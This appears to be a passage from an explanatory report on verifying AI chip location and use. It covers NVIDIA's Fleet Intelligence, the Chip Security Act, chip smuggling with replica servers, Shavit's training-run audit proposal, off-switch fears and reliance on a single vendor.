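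TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are. The rule's value depends largely on enforcement, since a smuggler can uninstall the agent and hope that nobody investigates the missing reports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

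NVIDIA says customers can use the tool to prove the identity and location of their GPUs in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls. An auditor should request a new check during the visit rather than accept a saved report.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks of this kind by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed. It was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a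 century.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. News reports differ on how strict this requirement is. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes a requirement for location verification, whereas ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to add tracking technology or a remote off-switch.

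The committee's text supports the second reading. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a definition that includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, with periodic audits as one option. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, "company attestations" and location signals from the GPU as possibilities. A company attestation is a statement by the company, with no signature from the hardware. The Commerce Department could therefore implement the act without hardware attestation.

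The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that some form of location check is practical, although it does not show that the check would withstand a determined smuggler.

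Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. The sampling calculation supports this objection, because an owner who knows the date can bring the chips back in time. In a similar case reported by Exame, US prosecutors accuse a group of smugglers of diverting about $510 million of servers to China within a few weeks in 2025 and using replica servers to deceive inspectors. No court had ruled on these allegations at the time of the report.

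Attestation would make that deception much harder. A replica with the right label still can't sign with the missing GPU's private key. To rule out a relay attack, the inspector would have to put the card in his own computer, with no network connection.

The act covers only the location of exported chips. It does not cover what those chips compute, or chips that stay in the United States, so an inspector could not use it to find out whether anyone had carried out a run of 10^25 operations.

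### Secrecy

Companies regard their weights, training data and methods as valuable secrets, and governments may have military reasons to keep inspectors out. Under Shavit's proposal, the inspector at first sees only hashes. The raw material goes only to the trusted cluster, which reports whether the transcript passed. A company that does not want inspectors in its building can send the selected chips to a neutral site after removing any storage that contains data.

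This moves the difficulty to the cluster. Both sides must trust that its results are correct and that it leaks nothing, even though each has a reason to tamper with it. It must also reproduce training runs from the company's own hardware closely enough for the comparison to work. Shavit concedes that maintaining such clusters may be quite challenging. Baker and colleagues would reduce the intrusion by exempting small users of computing, which also means accepting that small violations will go unnoticed.

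### Fear of a remote off-switch

If a foreign government can make a chip report its activity, it might also be able to make the chip stop. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* mentions that Chinese authorities have alleged that NVIDIA's products contain backdoors and "kill switches". NVIDIA denies this and has also resisted proposals for tracking hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes its earlier statement: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

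A chip can sign a report without accepting any command to disable it. Fleet Intelligence, for example, only observes, and customers can confirm this by reading its agent's source code. But the GPU's firmware is closed, so they have to rely on NVIDIA's statement that it contains no off-switch.

Some research proposals do not clearly separate verifying what a chip ran from controlling what it does. A guarantee processor could optionally enforce rules on the chip's behaviour. In one version of Shavit's scheme, the chip waits for a server to acknowledge each snapshot before it resumes, so anyone who runs that server or blocks the connection to it can halt the data centre. Saving the hashes on the chip avoids this but requires more physical inspections. Where an agreement includes enforcement, Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve each action.

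### Dependence on one country's vendor

Every step of GPU attestation depends on NVIDIA, an American company. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have to trust that NVIDIA had not helped the owner by signing firmware that skips the logging. Shavit recognises the danger of such collusion. A Chinese data-centre owner, in turn, worries that American agencies could misuse whatever access the firmware provides. Chips from another country's manufacturer would raise the same doubts with the sides reversed.

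One response is to publish the design of the root of trust so that anyone can examine it. Google's OpenTitan project has produced an open design, and Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to integrate another, called Caliptra. But a published design doesn't prove that the chip in the rack follows it. Inspectors would have to scan sample chips and compare their physical layout with the design files, and Baker and colleagues list how to do this as an unsolved problem.

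They also suggest collecting the evidence outside the vendor's control, with network taps and sensors that both sides have examined. These devices could monitor chips from any manufacturer, including older chips without attestation keys. But they would reveal less than the chip's own records, and the two governments would first have to agree on who makes the devices.
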